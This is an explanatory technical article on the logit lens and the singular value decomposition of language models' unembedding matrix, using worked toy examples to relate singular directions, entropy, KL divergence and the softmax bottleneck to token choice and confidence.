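# The logit lens and the singular directions of the unembedding matrix: what they say about token identity and confidence

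## From hidden state to next-token probabilities

The logit lens and the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix are two methods for studying how a language model arrives at its next word. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. In its last large operation, it multiplies its internal state by the unembedding matrix, a table of numbers, to produce a score for each candidate. The logit lens applies the same multiplication to states from partway through the network. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly a move along each one shifts the scores, which requires no input text. Interpretability researchers, who explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers, use both methods to find out which word a model favours and how strongly.

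### Tokens, hidden states and layers

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Write $V$ for the number of tokens in it. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which the blogger nostalgebraist first tried the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 256,000, according to Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*

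At each position in the text the model carries a vector of $d$ numbers, the hidden state. The number $d$ is far smaller than $V$: 1,600 in the largest GPT-2 and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. The hidden state starts out as one row of a lookup table, the input embedding, which holds a row for every token. A stack of $L$ layers then revises it. Each layer combines attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, with a small network (the MLP) that works on one position at a time. A layer never replaces the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it, a step that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put in one line (the numbering of layers differs slightly here):

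$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. Many papers call the hidden state the residual stream because each layer only adds to it. The model predicts the next token from $h_L$, the final hidden state at the last position.

A toy model makes the remaining steps easy to check by hand. Suppose its vocabulary has three tokens, "cup", "glass" and "the", and $d = 2$. The text so far is "She poured the milk into the", an example from *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), and the final hidden state is $(7, 1)$.

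### Normalization, logits and softmax

Before the unembedding comes a last rescaling, the final normalization. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write as

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h - m(h)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean $m(h)$ of the $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. It then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight in $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. The Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and multiplies by $\gamma$, without subtracting the mean or adding an offset.

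Either way, normalization removes the length of the hidden state. In the toy model, with RMSNorm and all learned weights equal to 1, the root mean square of $(7, 1)$ is 5 and the normalized state is $(1.4, 0.2)$. A hidden state of $(14, 2)$ would give the same result. The normalized state has length $\sqrt{d}$, or 48 in Gemma-2-2B, so Miyashita's description of RMSNorm as placing the state on the unit sphere is loose. But Miyashita correctly concludes that only the direction of the final hidden state affects the choice of token.

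The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row of $d$ numbers for each token. A token's logit, or score, is the inner product of its row with the normalized state, which is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. In the toy example, the rows are $(3, 3.5)$ for "cup", $(3, 2.5)$ for "glass" and $(-3, 3)$ for "the", which give logits of 4.9, 4.7 and −3.6.

The softmax turns logits $z_t$ into probabilities $p_t$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

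$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

"Cup" receives 55%, "glass" 45%, and "the" about 0.01%. Much of the later argument depends on two properties of the softmax. First, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every numerator and the total by the same factor. Second, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, since $\log(p_t/p_s) = z_t - z_s$. The gap of 0.2 between the logits of "cup" and "glass" therefore determines the odds between them, regardless of the logit of "the".

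### Entropy, KL divergence and confidence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

If "cup" and "glass" each have probability one half, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, it falls to 0.47 bits, and it reaches zero when one token has all the probability. If GPT-2 gave all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, the entropy would be at its maximum of 15.6 bits.

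From here on, confidence means low entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy depends only on the distribution's shape, so a model can be confident and wrong. Nor does this measure depend on whether the model writes "I am certain". Stolfo and colleagues also measure confidence by entropy, and they concede that it is a rough proxy for a concept without a precise definition.

To compare two distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

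$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_t p_t \log_2 \frac{p_t}{p'_t}$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as $p'$ gives less probability to tokens that $p$ considers likely. Going from an even split to 90/10 gives 0.74 bits. The reverse, from 90/10 to an even split, gives 0.53. The KL divergence is therefore not a distance, a point that readers of *interpreting GPT* raised and that led nostalgebraist to qualify the post's first picture of a prediction travelling along a path from layer to layer. The order of the arguments has to be stated each time. With $p$ for the distribution before some change to the model and $p'$ for the one after it, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p')$ is what Xu calls the prediction change. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats; one bit is 0.69 nats.)

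The two-token case also shows that the most likely token and the model's confidence can change separately. Suppose the model starts with 90% on "cup" and 10% on "glass". Swapping the two probabilities makes "glass" the most likely token but leaves the entropy at 0.47 bits. Changing them to 60% and 40% keeps "cup" on top, while the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits. The KL divergence is 2.54 bits for the swap and 0.33 bits for the second change, but we can't tell from its value alone which kind of change occurred.

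### Folding and centring

Careful analyses clean the unembedding matrix in two ways before decomposing it. The first is to fold the normalization's scale $\gamma$ into $W_U$. The normalization multiplies coordinate $j$ of the state by $\gamma_j$, and $W_U$ then multiplies it by the entries of its column $j$. Scaling column $j$ by $\gamma_j$ combines the two multiplications and gives the matrix $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$. The logits are unchanged, and Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, calls this step "mathematically equivalent" to the original. LayerNorm's offset $\beta$ becomes a per-token constant added to the logits in every context.

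Centring subtracts the average row from every row. In the toy model the average row is $(1, 3)$, so the centred rows are $(2, 0.5)$, $(2, -0.5)$ and $(-4, 0)$. The inner product of the average row with the normalized state is 2.0, so every logit drops by 2.0, to 2.9, 2.7 and −5.6. Subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so "cup" still has 55%.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so the normalized state has no component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and an analysis can drop that direction. Xu does this, so the cleaned matrix of Pythia-1B, an open research model whose hidden state has 2,048 coordinates, has 2,047 columns. RMSNorm models keep all $d$ directions.

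### The singular value decomposition

Call the folded and centred matrix $W$. Its singular value decomposition (SVD) is a way of choosing new axes for the hidden state. Out of all possible sets of $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, it picks one for which moves along different directions produce perpendicular changes in the logits, and it sorts the directions by the size of the change. As a formula,

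$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i\, v_i^\top$$

Each $v_i$ is a singular direction, a unit vector with $d$ entries. Each $a_i$ is a token pattern, a unit vector with $V$ entries, one per token. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the amplification. It is never negative, and the values are numbered from largest to smallest. If the normalized state moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$ along $v_i$, the logits change by $\varepsilon\,\sigma_i\,a_i$. Logits rise for tokens with positive entries in $a_i$ and fall for those with negative entries, in proportion to $\sigma_i$.

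In the toy model, the two singular directions happen to be the coordinate axes. The first has a singular value of 4.90, and a unit step along it raises the logits of "cup" and "glass" by 2 each and lowers the logit of "the" by 4. The second has a singular value of 0.71, and a unit step along it raises the logit of "cup" by 0.5, lowers that of "glass" by 0.5 and leaves that of "the" unchanged. The signs are arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both $a_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged.

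Strictly, the $v_i$ are directions of the normalized state. Moving the raw hidden state also changes the scale that the normalization divides by, so the logits no longer change in proportion to the step. Xu holds the scale at its original value to make the map linear. But the scale cannot always be ignored, because in several of the models that Stolfo and colleagues tested, entropy neurons (a type of last-layer neuron) change the model's confidence mainly by changing the scale.

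Folding and centring don't change any probabilities, but they change the matrix's singular value decomposition. Without centring, the toy matrix has singular values of 6.02 and 4.27 instead of 4.90 and 0.71, so its two directions differ much less in strength. Stolfo et al. and Xu both fold and centre, while Miyashita decomposes the matrix as the model stores it. The top-ranked direction in one paper may therefore not rank first in another, even for the same model.

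Notation can also cause confusion. With one row per token, as above, the $v_i$ are the right singular vectors and the $a_i$ the left ones. Many papers use the transpose of this matrix, which swaps the left and right singular vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) defines $W_U$ with $d$ rows and $V$ columns and puts the hidden state on its left. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) uses the same shape but transposes the matrix and puts the hidden state on the right. Under either convention, a singular vector with $d$ entries is a direction of the hidden state, and one with $V$ entries is a pattern over tokens.

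### One matrix or two

Some models use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, which is called weight tying or tied embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues report that GPT-2 and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, while Qwen3 models from 8 billion upward and OLMo 2 and 3 at every size use two separate matrices. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 are also tied and that DeepSeek-V3-Base is untied.

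*Representational Capacity* (2026) compared the input and output vectors of the same token in several untied models and found them largely perpendicular. A tied matrix has to serve both roles, so its SVD could mix them, but the matrix seems to be mostly an output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied version of OLMo-1B with an untied one by fitting the best linear map between each pair of matrices, then measuring the cosine similarity of matching token vectors (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular). The tied matrix scored 0.72 against the untied output matrix and 0.53 against the untied input matrix. The two models were trained on different versions of the dataset, which makes the comparison less clean, but GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied) gave the same ordering.

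### The logit lens as a formula

Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, the final state is any earlier state plus the updates still to come. The model's own output is therefore

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero, as Belrose and colleagues explain, and what remains is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

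This is the distribution the model would output if every layer after $\ell$ contributed nothing. If the toy model's hidden state is $(1, -2)$ one layer before the end, the lens gives "glass" 77% and "cup" 22%. The last layer then adds $(6, 3)$, the state becomes $(7, 1)$, and "cup" becomes more likely than "glass".

Implementations of the logit lens vary slightly. Nostalgebraist's original version left out the normalization's learned weights. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the model's own normalization, LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and decodes the hidden state twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP.

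Both methods depend on $W_U$, so for every singular direction we can ask which token becomes most probable when the hidden state moves along it, and how much more concentrated or spread out the distribution becomes.

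## What the algebra settles about tokens, logits and confidence

Part of the answer follows from the matrix and the softmax alone, before anyone runs a model. Let $u$ be the normalized state and $W$ the folded and centred matrix. The row $w_t$ of a token $t$ has one coordinate on every singular direction, and the token's logit is a sum over the same directions:

$$w_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i[t]\, v_i, \qquad z_t = w_t^\top u = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i[t]\,(v_i^\top u)$$

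Here $a_i[t]$ is the token's entry in the token pattern $a_i$. A direction adds much to a token's logit only if both this entry and the state's component along the direction are sizeable. The singular value scales their product.

### More tokens than directions

The largest GPT-2 has about 31 tokens for every direction, and Gemma-2-2B has 111, so most tokens can't have a direction to themselves. Centring rules this out for every token, because each column of the centred matrix $W$ sums to zero. Every token pattern with a non-zero singular value therefore sums to zero too, so it can't have just one non-zero entry. A step along its singular direction always raises some centred logits and lowers others.

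Combining directions does little to isolate a single token's logit. Suppose we want to raise the logit of "cup" by 1 and leave every other logit unchanged. The closest change that moving the state can produce captures a fraction $\sum_i a_i[t]^2$ of the squared length of the desired change. Averaged over the vocabulary, this fraction is about $d/V$, which is 3% for the largest GPT-2 and 0.9% for Gemma-2-2B. Models can still predict a single token with near certainty because its logit only has to be higher than the others, even if the logits of hundreds of related tokens also rise.

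The same expansion shows when a step changes which of two tokens ranks higher. If token $t$ leads token $s$, a step of size $\varepsilon$ along $v_i$ reverses their order once

$$\varepsilon\,\sigma_i\,(a_i[s] - a_i[t]) > z_t - z_s$$

A step along $v_i$ can reverse the order of two tokens' logits only if the tokens have different entries in $a_i$, however large $\sigma_i$ is. If the entries differ and the logits are close, even a direction with a small singular value can reverse the order.

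### Four tokens and two directions

An example with four tokens shows how misleading a singular value can be. Suppose that, after folding and centring, the rows of the unembedding matrix are $(3, 0.5)$ for "cup", $(3, -0.5)$ for "glass", $(-3, 0.5)$ for "car" and $(-3, -0.5)$ for "idea". The singular directions are the coordinate axes, with singular values 6 (the large direction) and 1 (the small direction). A unit step along the large direction raises the logits of "cup" and "glass" by 3 and lowers those of "car" and "idea" by 3. A unit step along the small direction raises the logits of "cup" and "car" by 0.5 and lowers those of "glass" and "idea" by 0.5.

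The normalized state starts at $(1, 0)$, which gives logits of 3, 3, −3 and −3, so "cup" and "glass" tie at 49.9% each. The steps below hold the normalization's scale fixed, so the state's length may change. Logit distance is the squared length of the change in the centred logits. Prediction change is the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one, here in nats.

| Move | New state | cup | glass | car | idea | Entropy (bits) | Logit distance | Prediction change (nats) |
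|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 along the large direction | (2, 0) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 1.00 | 36 | 0.012 |
| +1 along the small direction | (1, 1) | 72.9% | 26.8% | 0.18% | 0.07% | 0.86 | 1 | 0.120 |
| −1 along the large direction | (0, 0) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 36 | 0.676 |

The forward step along the large direction moves the logits 36 times as far, by logit distance, as the forward step along the small direction, but its prediction change is only a tenth as large. It only makes two already improbable tokens about 400 times less probable. The step along the small direction breaks the tie, raising "cup" to about 73%, and lowers the entropy by 0.16 bits, compared with 0.02 for the step along the large direction. In this state, the direction that $W$ amplifies least has more influence than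 the large direction on both the choice of token and the confidence.

The backward step limits this conclusion. A unit step backward along the large direction cancels the state and makes the four tokens equally probable, by far the biggest prediction change in the table. The large direction keeps "car" and "idea" improbable. Pushing further along it changes little because the softmax already gives those two tokens almost no probability.

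### Why the two measures disagree

The reason is general. Write $\delta_t$ for the change in token $t$'s logit. Substituting the softmax into the definition of the KL divergence gives an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \log \sum_t p_t\, e^{\delta_t} - \sum_t p_t\, \delta_t$$

For small changes, the leading term of this expression is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Xu calls it the Fisher term:

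$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t\Big(\delta_t - \sum_s p_s\,\delta_s\Big)^2$$

Both $F$ and the logit distance $D$ are sums over pairs of tokens, and they differ only in how they weight the pairs:

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{s<t} (\delta_s - \delta_t)^2, \qquad 2F = \sum_{s<t} p_s\, p_t\, (\delta_s - \delta_t)^2$$

Each bracket is the change in the log-odds between two tokens. Logit distance gives every pair the same weight. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1.26 billion pairs, and in any context nearly all of them include a token with almost no probability. The Fisher term weights each pair by the product of its two tokens' probabilities, so nearly all of it comes from pairs of likely tokens. For the step along the small direction in the example, the pair "cup" and "glass" contributes a quarter of the logit distance but more than 99% of the Fisher term.

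Logit distance is still a legitimate way to compare predictions. Xu points out that it equals the squared Aitchison distance, a standard measure for proportions that add up to one, which depends on their ratios. By that measure, making "car" 400 times less probable is a large change whether it started at 40% or at 0.12%, but in the second case the change would almost never affect a single sampled token. Which measure to use depends on whether the question concerns the whole vocabulary or the next token.

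For a single singular direction, the singular value drops out of the comparison altogether. A step $\varepsilon$ along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\varepsilon\sigma_i a_i$, so $D = \varepsilon^2\sigma_i^2$ and $F = \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\sigma_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{F}{D} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i)$$

for any $\sigma_i$ above zero. In the example the ratio is 0.125 for the small direction and about 0.0012 for the large one, a hundredfold difference that comes entirely from the token patterns and the current probabilities. A small singular value means that the vocabulary as a whole varies little along a direction. It leaves open how much the handful of plausible tokens vary there. It doesn't guarantee that they vary much, either: the algebra permits small directions that separate the leading candidates and small directions that separate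 nothing of interest. Only measurements on real models can show which kind trained models have.

The Fisher term is an approximation, and the table shows where it is inaccurate. For a unit step along the large direction, it gives 0.044 nats both forwards and backwards, but the true values are 0.012 forwards and 0.676 backwards. The approximation ignores skew. Almost all the probability is on tokens whose logits move one way, and a small remainder is on tokens whose logits move the other way. A forward step shrinks this remainder, while a backward step increases it exponentially. Along the small direction, the probability is split evenly between the two sides, so the approximation (0.125) is close to the true value (0.120).

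*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same fact in terms of the rows of the matrix. Small changes in the prediction depend on the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. In the example, if every token counts equally, the rows have variance 9 along the large direction and 0.25 along the small one. With the model's probabilities as weights, the variance along the large direction falls to 0.09, because "cup" and "glass" have the same coordinate there, while the variance along the small direction stays at 0.25. The geometry therefore changes with every context, although the SVD of $W$ is fixed.

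When a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, this covariance is nearly zero outside the few directions that separate them. Park and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle". The covariance then carries no information about the direction from "father" to "mother", and a small step in that direction barely changes the probabilities.

They also warn that "logit differences are not probabilities", and the backward step in the table illustrates why. The gap between the logits of "cup" and "glass" stays at zero, but the probability of each falls from 49.9% to 25% because "car" and "idea" become more likely. A step meant to favour one token over another can also make a third token the most likely. Park and colleagues found this in Gemma-3-4B when they pushed the final state from base verbs towards their third-person forms. On the way from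 "maintain" to "maintains", unrelated tokens such as "to" gained probability. Moving in a straight line between two states does not necessarily mix their predictions either. Logits change linearly along the line, so the probabilities at the midpoint are proportional to $\sqrt{p_t\,q_t}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions at the two ends. This favours tokens that are likely at both ends over tokens that are likely at only one. Halfway between a context that continues with "Paris" and one that continues with "Berlin", Park and colleagues found higher probabilities for tokens that suit both, such as "the" and "called".

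A prediction change is not yet an error. Training scores a model by its loss, the negative log probability of the token that actually comes next. If that token is $y$, Xu shows that the loss changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{loss} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') + \sum_t p_t\,\delta_t - \delta_y$$

After the step along the small direction, the loss falls by 0.38 nats if the next token is "cup" and rises by 0.62 nats if it is "glass". If the two are equally likely in the text, the loss rises by 0.12 nats on average, which is the prediction change. The loss on a single document can therefore fall even when the change makes the model worse on average, so an experiment needs many documents to distinguish damage from chance variation.

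### Temperature

One kind of logit change affects confidence and never affects which token ranks first. Multiply every logit by a positive factor $c$. The order of the tokens stays the same, and every ratio $p_t/p_s$ becomes $(p_t/p_s)^c$. Users of language models know this as temperature: dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as multiplying them by $c = 1/T$. Measured in nats, the entropy changes at the rate

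$$\frac{dH}{dc} = -c\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_c}(z)$$

where $p_c$ is the distribution after scaling. The rate is negative unless all tokens have the same logit, so raising $c$ always makes a model more confident and lowering it always makes the model less so. From the state $(1, 1)$, doubling the logits takes "cup" from 73% to 88%, and halving them takes it to 59%.

Multiplying all the logits by the same factor can't break a tie between tokens. The forward step along the large direction doubled the logits, from 3 and −3 to 6 and −6, and left "cup" and "glass" tied. No further scaling would push the entropy below 1 bit. For "cup" to get a probability near 1, the hidden state has to move along the small direction.

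Which of the two directions matters more also depends on temperature. At $T = 1$ in the example, a very short step along the small direction has a Fisher term 2.8 times that of an equally short step along the large one. The two terms are equal at a temperature of about 1.2. Above that, "car" and "idea" have enough probability for the large direction to have the larger term. As $T$ grows, the distribution approaches uniform, every pair of tokens gets the same weight, and the Fisher term becomes $D/(2V)$, which is 36 times as large for the large direction as for the small one. Xu derives the same limit for any vocabulary. The small direction's advantage in the table therefore depends on the prediction being concentrated.

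The final normalization fixes the length of the hidden state, so a model can't scale its logits just by making that state longer. It can scale them indirectly by adding a component along a direction of $W$ with a singular value of zero. This component contributes nothing to any logit, but it lengthens the hidden state, so the normalization divides by a larger number and every other component shrinks in proportion. If the length grows by a factor of 1.5, the logits shrink by the same factor, and the model predicts as if at temperature 1.5, which changes its confidence but not its most likely token. In models with LayerNorm the match is slightly off, because the learned offset adds a constant to each token's logit that doesn't shrink with the rest. The entropy neurons of the previous section work largely this way in several models. If the direction's singular value is small but not zero, the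 added component can change both the confidence and the most likely token.

### Sign, rotation and the choice of coordinates

So far the singular directions have looked like fixed properties of a model. Some of what they appear to express comes from conventions.

The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, as the previous section showed, so "the direction that raises cup" and "the direction that lowers cup" can be the same direction. Interpreting it requires reading both ends of its token pattern, and it doesn't matter which end the software labels positive.

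Rotation is a more serious problem. When two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their singular vectors are equally valid. If the rows in the example are instead $(3, 3)$, $(3, -3)$, $(-3, 3)$ and $(-3, -3)$, with the tokens in the same order, both singular values are 6. The coordinate axes give the same reading as before, in which one direction separates "cup" and "glass" from "car" and "idea". The decomposition is equally correct if the axes are turned by 45 degrees, but then one direction separates "cup" from "idea" and ignores the other two tokens, while the other direction separates "glass" from "car".

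Exact ties between singular values are rare in a trained model, but near-ties have almost the same effect, because a slight change to the weights can mix two directions whose singular values nearly coincide. The subspace spanned by a group of such directions is far more stable than the individual directions, provided a clear gap separates the group's singular values from the rest. In Xu's ten models, the singular values decline so smoothly that the largest one in the bottom band is within 0.3% of the next one above it. A label for a single direction in such a stretch is therefore unreliable, and even the edge of the band is chosen for convenience.

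Either cleaning step can reverse the ranking of the singular directions. Adding 10 to the second coordinate of every row in the original example shifts all the logits in a given state equally, so no probability changes. Without centring, however, the singular values become about 20 and 6, and the direction that separates "cup" from "glass" moves from last place to first. Folding can also reverse the ranking. If the model stores the rows as $(\pm 1, \pm 5)$ and the normalization multiplies the two coordinates by 3 and 0.1, the stored matrix has singular values of 10 and 2, with the cup–glass direction first. The folded matrix has singular values of 6 and 1, with that direction last.

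More generally, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, one can shift all token vectors by a constant and multiply them by any invertible matrix $A$, as long as one multiplies the states by the inverse transpose of $A$. For a given state, this changes every token's inner product by the same constant, so the probabilities stay the same. The singular values can change, so we can't determine them from a model's predictions alone. In the example, dividing the first coordinate of every row by 3 and the second by 0.5 gives rows of $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, and both singular values become 2.

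That particular rescaling has a name. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a way of measuring angles that respects meaning, so that concepts which can vary independently of each other come out perpendicular. They called it the causal inner product, and Park, Choe and Veitch estimate it as

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

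where $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are token vectors or differences between them, and the covariance counts every token in the vocabulary equally. The inverse covariance cancels the spread along each direction, so all singular values become equal and their ranking disappears. Xu adds the counterpart for the hidden state: the squared length of a step, measured in the matching way, is exactly its logit distance divided by $V$. Anyone who uses this inner product to compare changes of the state is using logit distance, with the same equal weight on implausible tokens.

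The algebra does not show whether the causal inner product captures meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique, reports that the perpendicular arrangements found in this line of work appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. If so, finding that two concepts are perpendicular is weak evidence that the model treats them as independent.

For a given change of the state, anything computed from the logits themselves, including $D$, $F$ and the KL divergence, is the same in every coordinate system. The choice of coordinates does affect which changes are singular directions and which steps are equally long. One reason to prefer the folded coordinates is that they give every normalized state the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, so a step of a given length is the same fraction of the state's length in every context.

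### Predictions the matrix cannot make

The shortage of directions also limits which distributions a model can output, a constraint researchers call the softmax bottleneck. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, state that in essentially all modern language models, the probability of a next token is proportional to the exponential of an inner product between two vectors of $d$ numbers, one for the context and one for the token. A table of the centred logits for every possible context therefore has rank at most $d$.

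In the four-token example, a distribution has three free numbers and the state supplies two. The missing one shows up as a rule. The logit of "cup" minus that of "glass" always equals the logit of "car" minus that of "idea", and therefore

$$p_{\text{cup}}\; p_{\text{idea}} = p_{\text{glass}}\; p_{\text{car}}$$

in every context. It follows that "cup" and "idea" can never both exceed 25%. If some text called for one or the other with equal probability, this model could not express it, however much it trained its earlier layers.

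The model also can't confidently favor one token over another in any context if their rows are nearly identical. Ignoring LayerNorm's offset, the state has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the gap between two logits can't exceed $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance between their rows. The rows of "cup" and "glass" are 1 apart, so their logits differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and the odds between them can't exceed about 4.1 to 1. Those odds alone would allow "cup" a probability of 80%, but it peaks at about 76% because part of the state's fixed length is needed to make "car" and "idea" unlikely.

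Some tokens may be unable to rank first alone. If the example had a fifth token, "mug", with the row $(3, 0)$, halfway between "cup" and "glass", its logit would always be the average of theirs. It could tie with them but never exceed both, and its probability couldn't exceed one third. (The extra row changes the average, which shifts all logits equally and doesn't affect the ranking.) More generally, if a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the logits have no per-token offsets, a token can rank first alone only if its row is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the rows.

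Xu credits Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) with observing that other tokens can bound a token's probability in this way, and Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) with analysing tokens that can never come first. The title of the second paper summarizes its result: *Low-rank softmax can have unargmaxable classes in theory but rarely in practice*. This fits the geometry, because a point in two dimensions easily falls inside the shape that the others form, while in thousands of dimensions nearly every point of a scattered cloud is a corner of that shape.

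The bottleneck constrains the logits for only one next token at a time. Golowich and colleagues found that in trained models, tables of logits for longer continuations are also close to low rank. They stress that the shape of the unembedding does not imply this. An OLMo-1B model with its initial, untrained weights has the same output bottleneck but did not show this pattern, so the pattern comes from training.

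### Why training might sort the directions this way

The example's numbers were chosen so that the large direction excludes implausible tokens and the small direction sets the odds between plausible ones. According to one theory, though, training would push a real matrix towards the same arrangement.

Most tokens never follow a given context. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, uses the example "She is excellent at her role as a". The training text may continue it with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother", at various frequencies, but not with "run" or "and". To match the text perfectly, a model must make the differences between the logits of the tokens that do occur equal the logarithms of their frequency ratios, which are finite. It must also give the tokens that never occur a probability of zero, which the softmax can't produce from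 finite logits. The loss therefore keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the logits of those tokens decrease without limit.

Thrampoulidis proves what gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does with these demands in a simplified model where the context vectors are fixed and only the output matrix learns. After many steps $k$, the matrix approaches

$$W_k \approx W^{*} + R_k\, \overline{W}^{\mathrm{mm}}$$

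The finite part $W^{*}$ sets the odds among the tokens that can occur. The matrix $\overline{W}^{\mathrm{mm}}$ has a fixed size and separates those tokens from the rest by the widest possible margin, while its multiplier $R_k$ grows without bound. The proof assumes that the training data allow a perfect fit. Having more dimensions than distinct contexts would guarantee this, but language models have far fewer.

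Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, train the context vectors too. The logits again split into two parts. One encodes how often each possible token follows a context. The other has low rank, depends only on which tokens can follow, not how often, and comes to dominate during training. The vectors for contexts that permit the same next tokens end up pointing the same way, apart from the finite part that encodes their different frequencies. This analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, whereas real models have fewer. The paper tests the analysis on small cases, including a four-layer transformer with 104 tokens, 128 dimensions and about 400 distinct contexts, trained until its loss nearly reached the theoretical minimum.

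*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, a follow-up by Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), examines the table of which word can follow which context. In a small artificial dataset about organisms, the largest singular value of this table corresponds to the split between plants and animals, and the next largest corresponds mainly to the split between mammals and other animals. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that a model trained with a squared-error loss instead of the usual one learns the components with larger singular values faster. The model would then learn broad categories earlier and represent them more strongly than finer distinctions.

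Applied to $W_U$, the theory predicts that directions with large singular values exclude implausible tokens, while those with small singular values distinguish among plausible ones. The step from the theorem to this prediction is a conjecture, as Xu acknowledges. In Thrampoulidis's proof, the finite and growing parts are perpendicular as whole matrices, but they can still share directions of the hidden state, so a single singular direction could contribute to both.

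Xu's measurements on ten trained models support the claim about small singular values but not the one about large ones. In all ten models, relative to random changes, changes in the bottom band shift probability between the two leading candidates more than changes in the top band do. If the top directions excluded the other tokens, disturbing them should mainly move probability between the two leading candidates and the rest of the vocabulary, and more so than disturbing the bottom band. Xu could establish this in one model, Qwen3-8B, and in none of the seven Pythia models. A proper test would have to follow the directions through training and compare models trained with different objectives.

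## Reading the matrix alone: singular values and the tokens along each direction

The weights of many models are public, so anyone can decompose $W_U$ and look at the singular values and token patterns that training produced.

### The shape of the spectrum

The spectrum of the unembedding matrix is its singular values in descending order. In Meta's LLaMA-2 13B, Cancedda found one large singular value, then a long tail that declines only at the very end. The spectra of the 7B and 70B versions look similar. The 13B model's input embedding has a smaller initial drop, with a top value only twice the second, and its relatively large values continue for longer.

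Miyashita gives figures for the start of the spectrum in Gemma-2-2B, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Model | First singular value | Second | First ÷ second | Twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | 32.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | 14.31 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 5.07 |

The first singular value is larger than the others in all three models, but the sizes aren't comparable between models because Miyashita does not fold the normalization's learned weights into the unembedding matrix. Folding them in could change even the ratios between singular values.

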